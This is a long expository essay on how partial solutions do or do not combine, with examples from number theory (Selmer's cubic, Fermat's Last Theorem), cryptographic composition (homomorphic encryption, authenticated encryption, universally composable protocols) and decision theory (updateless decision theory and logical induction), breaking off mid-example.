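For quadratic equations, partial answers can always be joined. The Hasse–Minkowski theorem covers equations with rational coefficients in which every term has degree two, such as ax² + by² + cz² = 0. Such an equation has a nonzero rational solution exactly when it has a nonzero solution in the real numbers and in the *p*-adic numbers for every prime *p*.

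The equation 5x² + 7y² = 13z² shows how to use the Hasse–Minkowski theorem. Nonzero real solutions are easy to find, and nonzero p-adic solutions might fail to exist only when p is 2, 5, 7 or 13.

- For 2, it is enough to look at remainders on division by 8. Taking x = z = 1 and y = 0 gives 5 on the left and 13 on the right, which differ by 8.
- For 5, taking x = 0, y = 2 and z = 1 gives 28 and 13, which differ by 15.
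- For 7, taking x = 2, y = 0 and z = 1 gives 20 and 13, which differ by 7.
- For 13, taking x = 3, y = 1 and z = 0 gives 52 and 0, which differ by 52.

None of these solves the equation, but together they prove that it has a solution. One is x = 3, y = 1, z = 2, since 45 + 7 = 52 = 13 × 4. The theorem gives no simple formula for combining the partial answers, like 10*a* + 6*b*, but a later result, Holzer's theorem, limits how large the smallest solution can be. Here x is at most 9, y at most 8 and z at most 5, so a short search will find it.

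Extra variables make the local conditions easier to meet. Like x² + y² = 3z², the four-variable equation x² + y² = 3(z² + w²) has only the zero solution, again because of remainders on division by 3. But adding a fifth square to the left allows a nonzero solution, 1² + 1² + 1² = 3(1² + 0²). Any quadratic equation of this kind in five or more variables has nonzero solutions in every *p*-adic system, so only the condition on real numbers remains. This is rather like the engineer who can get two properties at once with a larger budget.

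### Selmer's cubic

The guarantee stops at degree three. In 1951 the Norwegian mathematician Ernst Selmer published a study of cubic equations that includes

3x³ + 4y³ + 5z³ = 0.

It has nonzero solutions in the real numbers and in every *p*-adic system, but no nonzero rational solution.

Real solutions are easy to find by choosing x and y and solving for z. For every prime above 5, another theorem of Hasse's guarantees at least one suitable solution in remainders, which extends to higher powers of that prime. The following choices deal with the remaining primes, 2, 3 and 5, and with 7 as an example of the larger ones.

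| Prime | x, y, z | Value of 3x³ + 4y³ + 5z³ | Divisible by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 0 | 35 | 5 |
| 7 | 1, 1, 0 | 7 | 7 |

Each row is the start of an endless list. In the row for 3, for example, changing y from 1 to 7 gives 1,377, which is divisible by 81.

The Chinese remainder theorem can join all four rows. The numbers x = 2,241, y = 1,072 and z = 1,225 have the right remainders for every row, and the expression comes to 47,882,479,680, which is divisible by 8 × 9 × 5 × 7 = 2,520. The same method works for more primes or higher powers. But a solution has to make the expression exactly 0, and the theorem controls remainders but not size. As more primes are added, the joined numbers keep changing and never settle on one triple.

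In the example with multiples of 4 and 6, any two of the three conditions had a joint solution, but all three together did not. Selmer's cubic is a much worse case of the same problem. Any finite collection of its divisibility conditions has a joint solution, but the whole infinite collection has none. A researcher who found a joint solution for the first thousand primes, and then for the first two thousand, would seem to have excellent evidence for a solution that doesn't exist.

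Checking remainders can't show that the equation has no solution, so proving it takes other methods. One proof doubles the equation and rewrites it as (2y)³ + 6x³ = −10z³. Once the cube root of 6 is added to the number system, the left side can be factorised, and studying the possible factors rules out every solution.

### Studying the failure itself

Selmer's cubic belongs to a family of five. Merging some of its coefficients 3, 4 and 5 gives

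- 12x³ + y³ + 5z³ = 0
- 15x³ + 4y³ + z³ = 0
- 3x³ + 20y³ + z³ = 0
- 60x³ + y³ + z³ = 0

The last has an obvious solution, x = 0, y = 1, z = −1, so it is an elliptic curve (a smooth cubic curve with a rational point). A geometric rule lets us add two points on such a curve to get a third. The other four have local solutions everywhere but no rational solutions.

The Tate–Shafarevich group of an elliptic curve, written Ш, classifies failures like these. Its elements represent close relatives of the curve that have solutions in the real numbers and in every *p*-adic system. The zero element represents the case where there is also a rational solution, and every other element represents a failure to join local solutions. For 60x³ + y³ + z³ = 0, the group has nine elements, consisting of the zero element and two for each of the four curves without rational solutions. The elements can be added,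 and three copies of either element for Selmer's cubic add up to zero. If Ш contains only the zero element, local solutions guarantee a rational solution for every curve in the family.

Finding all the rational points on an elliptic curve is hard, but mathematicians can compute a finite list of candidates, the Selmer group, from local information. Some candidates come from actual rational points and the rest come from Ш, so anyone who knows how much Ш contributes can correct the estimate the list gives. The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture predicts the number of independent rational points of infinite order from counts of the curve's solutions modulo primes, and its full version includes the size of Ш.

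In 1970 Yuri Manin found a common cause for many failures of this type. The local conditions are linked even for quadratic equations in three variables, because the number of systems in which such an equation fails is always even. The equation x² + y² = 3z² fails for 3, so it must also fail in another system, which is the one for 2. Manin showed that for other equations a similar link can rule out every way of choosing one solution from each system, even when each system has solutions. This is called the Brauer–Manin obstruction, and it resembles the clash between remainders for 4 and 6, where both conditions fixed whether the number was even. In October, ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), a ranking made with language models, listed the question of whether the obstruction explains every failure for curves.

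Mathematicians conjecture that Ш is always finite. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, one of its seven prize problems. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, discusses solutions to the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem but none to this conjecture. Such statements can go out of date within days. According to Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced proofs of the abc conjecture and many other well-known number theory problems on 7 December, which Alpöge and a colleague had found with heavy use of the AI model Claude.

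### Fermat's Last Theorem, one exponent at a time

Partial answers can also fit together and still leave the problem unsolved. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Proving this for *n* = 4 and for every odd prime is enough, because a solution for any other exponent would give a solution for one of these. For example, a solution for *n* = 15 would give one for *n* = 3, with a⁵, b⁵ and c⁵ in place of a, b and c. By 1840 mathematicians had proved the theorem for 3, 4, 5 and 7. These proofs could not conflict, since each covers a different case, but they left infinitely many primes unproved.

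Around 1850 Ernst Kummer proved a large class of cases together. He used a number *ζ*, other than 1, with ζᵖ = 1 to split aᵖ + bᵖ, which must equal cᵖ, into the *p* factors a + b, a + ζb, a + ζ²b and so on. If two whole numbers share no prime factor and their product is a cube, each must be a cube, as in 8 × 27 = 216 = 6³. If the same held for the new factors, each would be a *p*th power, and Kummer could derive a contradiction.

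That step requires every number to split into primes in only one way, which can fail in larger number systems. For example, if √−5 is included, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these factors splits further. Kummer introduced "ideal numbers", extra factors that make the splitting unique again. The class number of a system measures how far unique splitting fails without them. Kummer's proof works if *p* does not divide the class number of the system containing *ζ*, and such a prime is called regular.

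A simpler test uses the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that appear in formulas for sums of powers. A prime *p* is regular if it divides none of the numerators of the Bernoulli numbers from the second to the (*p* − 3)th. The twelfth is −691/2730, so 691 is irregular. The only irregular primes below 100 are 37, 59 and 67.

Kummer's proof for regular primes was enormous progress on the list of exponents, but it is hard to say how much closer it brought a proof of the whole theorem. By 1993, refinements of his method and extensive computing had settled every exponent up to four million, but infinitely many remained. Carl Ludwig Siegel conjectured that about 61% of primes are regular, and so covered by Kummer's proof. When *Almost all primes are partially regular* appeared in February 2026, this was still unproved, and nobody had proved even that there are infinitely many regular primes.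 That paper shows that almost every prime passes a weaker test, which checks only some of the Bernoulli numbers.

Andrew Wiles completed the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by a different route, which doesn't depend on whether a prime is regular. In the 1980s Gerhard Frey had suggested turning a supposed solution aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ into the elliptic curve y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ). Kenneth Ribet proved that this curve could not be modular, which means, roughly, that it could not correspond to a certain kind of highly symmetric function. Wiles then proved that every elliptic curve in a class including Frey's is modular. A solution would therefore produce a curve that is both modular and not modular, so no solution exists. This made the earlier partial results, which covered exponents up to four million, unnecessary. The abc conjecture, if true, would also imply the theorem for all sufficiently large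 exponents, without using modular curves or regular primes.

The parts of Wiles's proof did eventually fit together. Bailey (2026) recounts in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem* that the 1993 version contained an error, and that Wiles needed the help of a former student, Richard Taylor, to complete the version published in 1995. It is 129 pages long and relies on many earlier results. Mathematicians can build on so much earlier work because a later step needs only the statement of an earlier theorem, however complicated its proof. This also lets them divide up the checking. In 2026, Claude completed a formal proof, which software can verify down to the axioms.

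Kummer's tools have stayed useful much longer than the list of exponents. Richard Dedekind turned ideal numbers into ideals, which are now basic to algebraic number theory, and the proof about Selmer's cubic uses them to study factors involving the cube root of 6. In the twentieth century, Kenkichi Iwasawa extended Kummer's work on class numbers to infinite towers of number systems. Wiles tried an approach based on Iwasawa's theory, then abandoned it for a second method, which contained the error. In September 1994, he saw that what made the second method fail was what the first one needed. Together, the two approaches produced the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, though each had failed alone.

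This supports Demski's view that a partial solution can be valuable for the methods behind it, even if it never becomes part of the final answer. But Fermat's Last Theorem may have had less to do with Kummer's ideal numbers than it seems. Kummer was mainly interested in reciprocity laws, which describe when one number is a power modulo another, and he developed the ideal numbers largely to study these laws. He would probably have invented them even without Fermat's problem.

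## Cryptography: secure parts, insecure combinations and proofs of composition

Wiles could join two failed approaches because each had what the other lacked. By 1999 cryptographers seemed to have a similar pair. One encryption scheme let a computer multiply numbers it couldn't read, and another let it add them. Nobody managed to join the two, and the first scheme to allow both operations without limit, which came in 2009, was not built from either of them.

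### Calculating with encrypted numbers

Encryption turns a message into a ciphertext, which only the holder of a secret key can read. *On Data Banks and Privacy Homomorphisms* (Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos, 1978) describes a small loan company that keeps its records on a shared computer and doesn't trust the programmers who run it. If the company encrypts its records, the computer can store them but can't work out the average loan or next month's income. The company could buy its own computer, or fetch the data and do the sums at the office. The paper proposes a third option, a kind of encryption that lets the shared computer do the sums without decrypting anything.

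One of their examples was RSA, which Rivest and Adleman had recently invented with Adi Shamir. The public key is a pair of numbers, *n* and *e*, where *n* is the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a message, the sender raises it to the power *e* and keeps the remainder on division by *n*. With *n* = 33 and *e* = 3, the message 2 becomes 8, and 4 becomes 31, because 4³ = 64 = 33 + 31. Multiplying the two ciphertexts gives 248, which leaves remainder 17, and 17 is also the encryption of 8. The computer has multiplied 2 by 4 without decrypting either. Adding the ciphertexts gives 39, which leaves remainder 6, but the encryption of 2 + 4 is 18. Decrypting that remainder gives 30 instead of the correct sum, 6.

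Real keys are hundreds of digits long, but this plain version of RSA would still be unsafe, because it always encrypts the same message the same way. An eavesdropper who suspects the message is 4 can encrypt 4 and compare the result with the encrypted message. In practice people first pad each message with random digits, which prevents this attack but also means that multiplying two encrypted messages no longer gives the encryption of their product.

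Pascal Paillier's 1999 scheme allows addition of encrypted messages. Without its randomizing step, it encrypts a message *m* as the remainder when (*n* + 1) to the power *m* is divided by *n*². With *n* = 33 again, 2 becomes 67 and 4 becomes 133. Multiplying these ciphertexts and dividing by 33² = 1,089 leaves a remainder of 199, which is the encryption of 6. The randomizing step multiplies each ciphertext by a random number raised to the power *n*, which hides the message from anyone who doesn't know the factors of *n*. Addition still works because the product of two *n*th powers is also an *n*th power.

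In RSA the message is the base of a power, and in Paillier's scheme it is the exponent. Multiplying powers with the same exponent multiplies the bases, and multiplying powers with the same base adds the exponents. RSA therefore allows encrypted numbers to be multiplied, Paillier's scheme allows them to be added, and no intermediate design between the two allows both. Storing every number twice, once under each scheme, would not solve the loan company's problem. To calculate 2 × 4 + 2, the computer would first make an RSA encryption of 8, but it would need a Paillier encryption of 8 to add the 2. Converting one into the other would require decrypting it with the secret key, which the company wanted to avoid.

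Rivest and colleagues also proposed schemes that allow both operations, but these were weak. Rivest said in the discussion after the talk, "I do not consider any of them very satisfactory". In *On Privacy Homomorphisms*, Brickell and Yacobi later broke all four proposed schemes that allow addition.

### One multiplication

Boneh, Goh and Nissim, in *Evaluating 2-DNF Formulas on Ciphertexts* (2005), extended an additive scheme to allow multiplication, but only one round of it. The message is an exponent, much as in Paillier's scheme, so multiplying two ciphertexts adds the messages. To multiply the messages, they used a pairing, a function on certain elliptic curves that takes two powers with exponents *a* and *b* and returns a power with exponent *a* × *b*. The result belongs to a different set of numbers, in which the computer can still add messages but has no pairing, so it can't multiply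 them again.

One multiplication is enough to answer some of the loan company's questions. To find next month's interest, the computer multiplies each balance by its interest rate and adds up the results. Compound interest over two months takes two multiplications (balance × rate × rate), which is one too many. The answer also has to be fairly small, because it is stored as an exponent that the key holder has to search for. If the answer could be anything up to a trillion, the search takes about a million steps.

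Other schemes already allowed unlimited additions and multiplications, but with enormous ciphertexts. In Polly Cracker, by Michael Fellows and Neal Koblitz, each ciphertext is a polynomial, and its length can grow exponentially with the number of successive operations. An even simpler trick is for the computer to send back the encrypted data with a note of the calculation it was supposed to do, so that the company decrypts the data and does the calculation itself. *A Fully Homomorphic Encryption Scheme* (Gentry, 2009) rules this out by setting a limit on the work of decryption that doesn't depend on the length of the calculation. Like the limit of 20 that ruled out 144 as a multiple of both 4 and 6, this limit excludes an easy way to meet both conditions.

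### Noise and bootstrapping

Craig Gentry's scheme uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. He explains the idea in *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* through a later, simpler version that uses only whole numbers.

The secret key is an odd number, say 101. To encrypt a 0 or a 1, one picks a small number, called the noise, that is even for 0 and odd for 1, and adds a random multiple of 101. For instance, 1 might become 5 + 20 × 101 = 2,025, and 0 might become 4 + 31 × 101 = 3,135. To decrypt, the key holder finds the distance to the nearest multiple of 101 and checks whether it is odd or even.

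| Calculation | Resulting ciphertext | Distance from nearest multiple of 101 | Decrypts to | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 0 | 5,160 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 × 0 | 6,348,375 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 × 0 × 1 | 12,855,459,375 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Both operations work, and a computer can build any calculation on 0s and 1s out of them. In the last row, however, the noise has grown to 5 × 4 × 5 = 100, which is more than half of 101, so the nearest multiple is the wrong one.

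The scheme needs noise. Without it, the two ciphertexts would be 2,020 and 3,131, and Euclid's method for finding common divisors would immediately give the key, 101. With noise and large enough numbers, finding the key seems very hard. A longer key leaves room for more noise but only postpones the failure. Gentry suggests sizes that depend on a security setting, λ. If λ is 100, the noise starts at 100 binary digits and the key has 10,000, so the computer can multiply nearly 100 fresh ciphertexts. A single encrypted 0 or 1 then takes up more than a gigabyte.

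Decrypting a ciphertext and encrypting it again would remove the accumulated noise, but the computer doesn't have the key. Gentry's solution, called bootstrapping, gives it the key in encrypted form. The company encrypts the first key under a second one and publishes the result. When a ciphertext gets too noisy, the computer encrypts its digits under the second key, then runs the decryption procedure on the encrypted digits with the encrypted key. This produces the original 0 or 1, encrypted under the second key. The old noise is gone, and the new noise depends only on how complicated the decryption procedure is. Gentry compares this to making jewellery in a locked box with built-in gloves that stiffen after a minute. The worker puts the box inside a second box, which already contains the key to the first, and unlocks the first box inside it.

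If a scheme can carry out its own decryption and still has room for one more operation, it can perform any number of operations. Gentry's first version couldn't quite do this. The whole-number version has the same problem, because decryption involves dividing by the secret key, and dividing such long numbers takes far more multiplications than the noise allows. A longer key doesn't help, because it makes the division longer too. Gentry's solution was to give part of the decryption to whoever produces the ciphertext. The public key includes a long list of numbers, and a small secret selection from the list adds up to almost exactly 1 divided by the key. Whoever produces the ciphertext multiplies it by every number on the list, so decryption only has to add up the right products. But the scheme's users also have to assume that nobody can work out the secret selection.

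The result also gets round a limit that Rivest and colleagues had thought unavoidable in 1978. They pointed out that a computer able to encrypt numbers of its choice and compare them with the company's could work out the amount of any loan by repeatedly narrowing the range. They concluded that comparisons generally had to be left out, so the company couldn't ask how many loans were over $5,000. Their argument was correct, but it only applied to comparisons whose outcome the computer could see. Gentry's scheme encrypts the outcome of each comparison, so the company can ask the question.

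### What Gentry used from the earlier schemes

Gentry rejected schemes like RSA because they decrypt by raising a number to a large power, and nobody knew how to do that in few enough successive steps for bootstrapping. Lattice schemes decrypt with little more than a matrix-vector multiplication, and some already allowed addition, with noise that grew as ciphertexts were added. This family of partial solutions therefore led fairly directly to the joint one, although a different family had come closest by 2005.

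The older schemes helped in a more abstract way. Gentry shows that many of them, including those of Paillier and of Boneh and colleagues, hide a message by adding a random member of an ideal. An ideal is a set, such as the multiples of 101, whose members stay in the set when they are added together or multiplied by anything else. A lattice scheme of this form would be insecure, because anyone can test whether a point belongs to the lattice, so Gentry used two ideals and added noise. The trick of publishing a hint about the key came from separate research on how a smartcard can use an untrusted server to help with its calculations.

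Gentry guesses that RSA, which by accident allowed encrypted numbers to be multiplied, led Rivest and colleagues to wonder what other computations on encrypted data might be possible. The partial solutions were also useful on their own, since counting encrypted votes takes only addition.

This resembles logical induction, where the finished algorithm contained neither of the early ones. The company that stored every number twice had no way to move a message between two schemes without exposing it, and decrypting under encryption makes this possible. In 2011 Gentry and Shai Halevi described a version of bootstrapping that does its multiplications in ElGamal, a scheme from the 1980s that can only multiply, and then moves the products into a noisy scheme that adds them. So a multiplying scheme and an adding scheme did eventually work together, after someone had solved the whole problem by another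 route. *A Simple BGN-type Cryptosystem from LWE*, by Gentry, Halevi and Vaikuntanathan, also reproduced the capability of the 2005 scheme, many additions and one multiplication, using lattices instead of a pairing.

### Encrypting and authenticating

For most users of encryption, the property the loan company wanted is a defect. In the RSA example, anyone can double the hidden 4 by multiplying its ciphertext by 8, the encryption of 2. If the 4 is an amount to be paid, the recipient wants to know that nobody has changed it.

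A message authentication code, or MAC, solves this second problem. The sender uses a secret key shared with the receiver to calculate a short tag from the message. The receiver recalculates the tag and rejects the message if the two tags differ. An attacker without the key can't produce the right tag for a new message. A MAC isn't meant to hide the message, just as encryption isn't meant to prevent changes to it.

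Unlike RSA and Paillier's scheme, encryption and a MAC can both work on the same message, and the only question is how to connect them. *Authenticated Encryption* (Bellare and Namprempre, 2000) studied three ways, assuming that the encryption and the MAC are each secure and have separate keys.

| Order | What the sender transmits | Message stays hidden | Receiver rejects new messages | Receiver rejects any altered ciphertext |
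|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt-and-MAC | The encrypted message, and a tag for the message | Not guaranteed | Guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| MAC-then-encrypt | The message and its tag, encrypted together | Guaranteed | Guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Encrypt-then-MAC | The encrypted message, and a tag for the ciphertext | Guaranteed | Guaranteed | Guaranteed |

With encrypt-and-MAC, the tag can reveal information about the message. Most MACs produce the same tag for the same message, so an eavesdropper can tell when a message is repeated, even if the encryption looks different each time.

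The weakness of MAC-then-encrypt is less obvious. A secure encryption scheme hides messages just as well if it is changed to end every ciphertext with an extra 0 that the receiver ignores. But an attacker can then change the 0 to a 1, and the receiver will accept the altered ciphertext because the message and tag inside are intact. This matters if the attacker can get other ciphertexts decrypted, perhaps by tricking the receiver, because a receiver who refuses to decrypt the original might well decrypt the altered copy.

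Encrypt-then-MAC avoids both problems. The tag depends only on the ciphertext, which the eavesdropper can see anyway, and any change to the ciphertext calls for a new tag. (The last entry in the table requires a slightly stronger MAC, for which an attacker can't even find a second valid tag for something already tagged.)

"Not guaranteed" means that some secure encryption scheme and some secure MAC fail when combined in that order, though many pairs are fine. Bellare and Namprempre showed that encrypt-then-MAC works with any secure encryption scheme and any secure MAC, so one team can choose the encryption and another the MAC without checking the pair.

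Even this guarantee depends on details that are easy to miss. *Reconsidering Generic Composition* (Namprempre, Rogaway and Shrimpton, 2014) found that an international standard, ISO 19772, cited the result but got the combination wrong. Many standard encryption methods need an extra starting value for each message. The proof covers encryption with a random starting value that is included in the ciphertext. The standard didn't require the value to be random and left it out of the data used to compute the tag. In CBC, a common encryption method, flipping a bit of the starting value flips the same bit in the first block of the decrypted message, and the tag still matches.

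Namprempre and colleagues then examined 160 ways of combining a MAC with encryption that takes a starting value. Eight are always secure, with good bounds on an attacker's chances, and two more are secure with weaker bounds. They couldn't settle two others, and the remaining 148 are insecure or make no sense. Some of the secure ones are closer to MAC-then-encrypt, so "always encrypt first" is too simple a summary of the earlier result.

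### Proofs that reveal nothing, run twice

A protocol can fail when combined with a copy of itself, just as different tools such as encryption and a MAC can fail when combined. The best-known examples are zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Suppose a prover wants to show that they know a secret number *s* whose square leaves a certain remainder when divided by a large number *n*. The prover picks a random number *r* and sends the remainder of *r*². The verifier tosses a coin to decide whether to ask for *r* or *r* × *s*, and can check either answer by squaring it. Each answer by itself is a random number. Someone who doesn't know *s* can prepare for one of the two questions but not both, so the verifier catches them half the time. After 20 rounds, the chance of cheating successfully is about one in a million.

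To prove that the verifier learns nothing about *s*, cryptographers describe a simulator, a program that produces a realistic record of the conversation without access to *s*. The simulator guesses the coin toss, prepares for that question, and starts the round again if it guessed wrong. This takes two attempts per round on average, or about 40 for all 20 rounds. The verifier could have run this program alone, so the verifier learned nothing new from the real conversation.

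To save time, the prover and verifier might run all 20 rounds at once. The simulator then has to guess 20 coin tosses together, which takes about a million attempts, and with 100 rounds it would in practice never finish. This proof of safety therefore no longer works, though the faster protocol may still leak nothing. Goldreich and Krawczyk showed in *On the Composition of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems* (1990) that, for a hard enough statement, no simulator that treats the verifier as a sealed box can work for this type of protocol. In protocols of this type, the number of messages is fixed, the verifier sends only coin tosses, and cheating almost never succeeds.

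They also found protocols that are safe to run once but not twice. Roughly, the prover reveals the secret to anyone who gives the right password, and tells the password to anyone who doesn't. A single conversation is harmless, because the password looks like random digits and the verifier has no use for it in that conversation. In a second conversation, the verifier uses it to get the secret.

The original definition of zero knowledge allowed this because it considered only verifiers who start out knowing nothing except the statement. Cryptographers fixed the definition by requiring that the verifier learn nothing new, no matter what they already knew, including anything from earlier conversations. Protocols that meet the stronger definition stay safe when people run them one after another. But Goldreich and Krawczyk showed that none of the definitions known in 1990 guaranteed safety when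 people run protocols at the same time.

### Universal composability

Cryptographers changed the subproblem rather than checking each new combination of protocols. They changed what they required of a single protocol so that one kind of combination was always safe. *Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2001) did the same for protocols running alongside any others, at any time.

A commitment protocol can meet its own security requirements and still leave an auction insecure. The protocol works like a sealed envelope. Alice commits to a bid that Bob can't read and that she can't change before opening it. One method uses two public numbers, *g* and *h*. Alice picks a random *r* and publishes *g* to the power of the bid, multiplied by *h* to the power *r*. This meets both requirements, but Bob can multiply Alice's commitment by *g* and submit the result, which is a commitment to one dollar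 more. When Alice reveals the bid and *r*, Bob adds a dollar to the bid, reveals the same *r*, and wins.

Canetti's definition starts with an ideal functionality, an imaginary trusted party that does its task perfectly. For commitments, this party takes Alice's bid in private, tells Bob only that a bid exists, and announces the bid when Alice asks. A protocol is secure if using it is as good as using the trusted party.

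To make "as good as" precise, Canetti introduces an environment, a program that stands for everything outside the protocol. It chooses everyone's inputs, sees their outputs, and exchanges messages with the attacker throughout. In one world, people run the real protocol and the attacker interferes with it. In the other, they use the trusted party, and a simulator takes the attacker's place and must make up everything the attacker would have seen and done. The protocol is secure if for every attacker there is a simulator such that no environment can distinguish the two worlds with more than a negligible advantage.

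Alice's commitment method fails this test. In the real world, Bob can always bid one dollar more than Alice. In the ideal world, the simulator must give the trusted party Bob's bid while Alice's is still secret, so it can't ensure that his bid is one dollar higher.

The composition theorem covers any larger protocol built around the trusted party, such as an auction with ideal envelopes. If a commitment protocol meets the definition, the auctioneer can use it in place of the trusted party, and no environment can distinguish the two versions of the auction. To see why, suppose some environment could. Then the auction and that environment would together form a larger environment that can distinguish the commitment protocol from the trusted party, which the definition rules out. If the auction uses a million commitments, one can swap them one at a time. If each swap gives an environment an advantage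 of at most 10⁻¹⁸, a million swaps give it at most 10⁻¹².

One team can therefore design the auction without knowing how the commitments work, while another designs the commitments without knowing about the auction. The ideal functionality serves the same purpose as the statement of an earlier theorem in Wiles's proof, which was all that a later step needed from that theorem. Encrypt-then-MAC gave a guarantee for only one connection between two tools, whereas Canetti's theorem covers every connection, including ones that nobody had thought of when they designed the parts.

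### The price of the guarantee

The stronger subproblem is harder, and sometimes it has no solution. Canetti and Fischlin proved in *Universally Composable Commitments* that no two-party protocol can meet the new definition for commitments if the parties share no setup in advance.

The reason is that when the person making the commitment is dishonest, the simulator has to give the trusted party the committed value immediately. The simulator for the square-root proof could restart a round after a bad guess, but this one cannot rewind the environment, so it must extract the value from the messages alone. If it can do this with only the information an honest receiver has, a dishonest receiver can run the same program and read every commitment before it is opened.

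Canetti and Fischlin got around this by giving both people a common reference string, which is random data that someone publishes before they start. Suppose the string contains a public encryption key, and each commitment includes the committed value encrypted under that key. In the real world nobody has the matching secret key, so the receiver can't read the value. In the ideal world the simulator generates the string itself and keeps the secret key, so it can read the value immediately. A second hidden key lets the simulator commit on behalf of an honest person without knowing the value, then fill it in later.

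With such a string, commitment protocols exist and the composition theorem applies to them. But users have to trust whoever produced the string, since anyone who secretly kept the key could read every commitment. For two strangers with no institution they both trust, the need to trust a third party may be a large part of the problem they wanted the protocol to solve.

Prabhakaran and Sahai (2004), in *New Notions of Security*, changed the definition to give the simulator a different advantage. It can use more computing power than any realistic attacker has, which lets it extract values that a real receiver can't. The environment gets the extra power too, which keeps the composition theorem valid but means that the other protocols in the system have to stay secure against an opponent with the same power. *Adaptive Hardness and Composable Security in the Plain Model from Standard Assumptions*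 continues this work with protocols that need no common string and rely on more conventional assumptions.

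## Decision theory: two solutions that have not been joined

Decision theory has two partial solutions that nobody has joined. Updateless decision theory is a rule for choosing well when others can predict the choice, but it assumes an agent that has already worked out every consequence of its beliefs. Logical induction is a way to form beliefs without that assumption, but it includes no rule for making decisions, and attempts to base updateless decisions on those beliefs have gone badly. Cryptographers were in a similar position for years, with some schemes that could add encrypted numbers and others that could multiply them, until Gentry found one that allowed both without limit.

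### Counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009, a very reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $1,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. The agent knows all this, and the coin has landed heads.

Before the toss, an agent that could commit to paying would do so, because it would lose $100 half the time and gain $1,000 the other half, an average gain of $450. An agent that refuses gets nothing either way. After the toss, an agent that updates on heads gives tails a probability of zero. Paying would now cost $100 and bring in nothing, so it refuses. Causal and evidential decision theory, the two best-known theories, both lead to this refusal. The agent has its facts right, but before the toss it would have paid to prevent its later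 choice.

Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, also from 2009, removes the conflict by having the agent choose using its original beliefs. When the agent sees heads, it chooses the response to heads that had the highest expected value before the toss, which is to pay. It still has to notice that the coin landed heads to know which part of its plan to carry out.

Dai's first version chose one response at a time, which can lead an agent to choose badly. Suppose someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, and asks again, saying that this is the second try. Two greens earn $10, two reds earn $5, and one of each earns nothing. If the agent thinks the chance that its other choice is green is less than one in three, red has the higher expected payoff. The later version chooses a policy, which is a full set of responses to every possible observation,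 and gets the $10.

For an agent with an ordinary prior (a fixed set of starting probabilities), this works very well. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proves that an agent of the later kind never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. The proof assumes that the world is fair, meaning that payoffs depend on how the agent behaves and not on how it thinks. For any policy that includes rewriting itself, there is then another policy that behaves identically without the rewriting and earns the same payoff, so the agent gains nothing by rewriting itself.

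The proof ignores the computation needed to find the best policy. In *UDT1.01*, the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor (2024) tried to adapt the theory to agents with limited computing power. With two actions and two possible observations at each of ten steps, an agent has 1,023 situations to plan for and 2¹⁰²³ policies to compare, a number with 308 digits. The agent also needs to know from the start who might be predicting it, how well, and how they will act on their predictions. Diffractor complains that discussions of the theory put all this into the prior without explaining how an agent could have learned it.

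### Actions the agent never takes

A natural way to join the two solutions is for an agent to use a logical inductor's prices as its beliefs. Less than a year after the logical induction paper came out, Garrabrant explained in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) why this fails.

One obstacle appears even when the agent has to choose between $5 and $10. The agent compares the market's estimates of what it will get from each option and picks the option with the higher estimate. Traders set these estimates with conditional bets. If the agent takes the $5, the market cancels and refunds every bet about what happens if it takes the $10.

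Suppose one trader starts with most of the money. It keeps the estimate for the $5 correct and the estimate for the $10 near zero, so the agent takes the $5. The trader's bets about the $5 were accurate and the market cancels its bets about the $10, so the trader loses nothing and does the same the next day. The other traders can't afford to move the price, and they wouldn't earn anything by betting against it, because the market would cancel their bets too. The agent can take the $5 forever without anyone exploiting the market, so the market still meets the logical induction criterion.

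In this example, the agent could prove that taking the $10 yields $10. Sam Eisenstat pointed out in a comment on the post that an inductor would choose correctly if it assigned probability 1 to everything already proved and followed basic logic. But an agent usually can't prove what its actions will cause and has to generalise from experience. Another reader suggested having the market give every action at least a small probability. Eisenstat replied that the rich trader loses money only if the agent actually takes the $10 sometimes.

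Exploration makes this happen. Whenever an action's market probability falls below, say, 1%, the agent takes that action. Every action therefore occurs occasionally, the absurd bets lose money, and the agent learns to take the $10 nearly always. But an agent that tries everything will sooner or later try something disastrous.

A worse drawback appears in cases like Newcomb's problem, where a predictor fills a closed box with money only if it expects the agent to leave a second box behind. In Garrabrant's version, the market is the predictor. The agent gets the $5 or the $10, plus $100 times the market's probability that the agent takes the $5.

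| Market's probability that the agent takes the $5 | Total if it takes the $5 | Total if it takes the $10 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | $104 | $109 |
| 1% | $6 | $11 |

The agent would do best by being in the top row and nearly always taking the $5. But the market can't predict which days the agent will explore, so its prediction is the same on those days as on any other. Whenever the agent explores, it finds that taking the $10 earns it $5 more. It learns to take the $10, the market's prediction adjusts, and the agent ends up with $11 a day instead of $104. Exploration shows what happens when the agent departs from its policy once, unpredictably, but most of the money depends on the policy itself.

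### No prior to return to

A predictor powerful enough to foresee the exploration would remove this difficulty, because it would reward the days when the agent explores the $5. Garrabrant therefore assumed such a predictor for the other obstacle, but gave the agent a random bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, that the predictor can't see. If the bit is 1, the agent gets up to $100 extra, depending on how sure the predictor is that the agent would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0.

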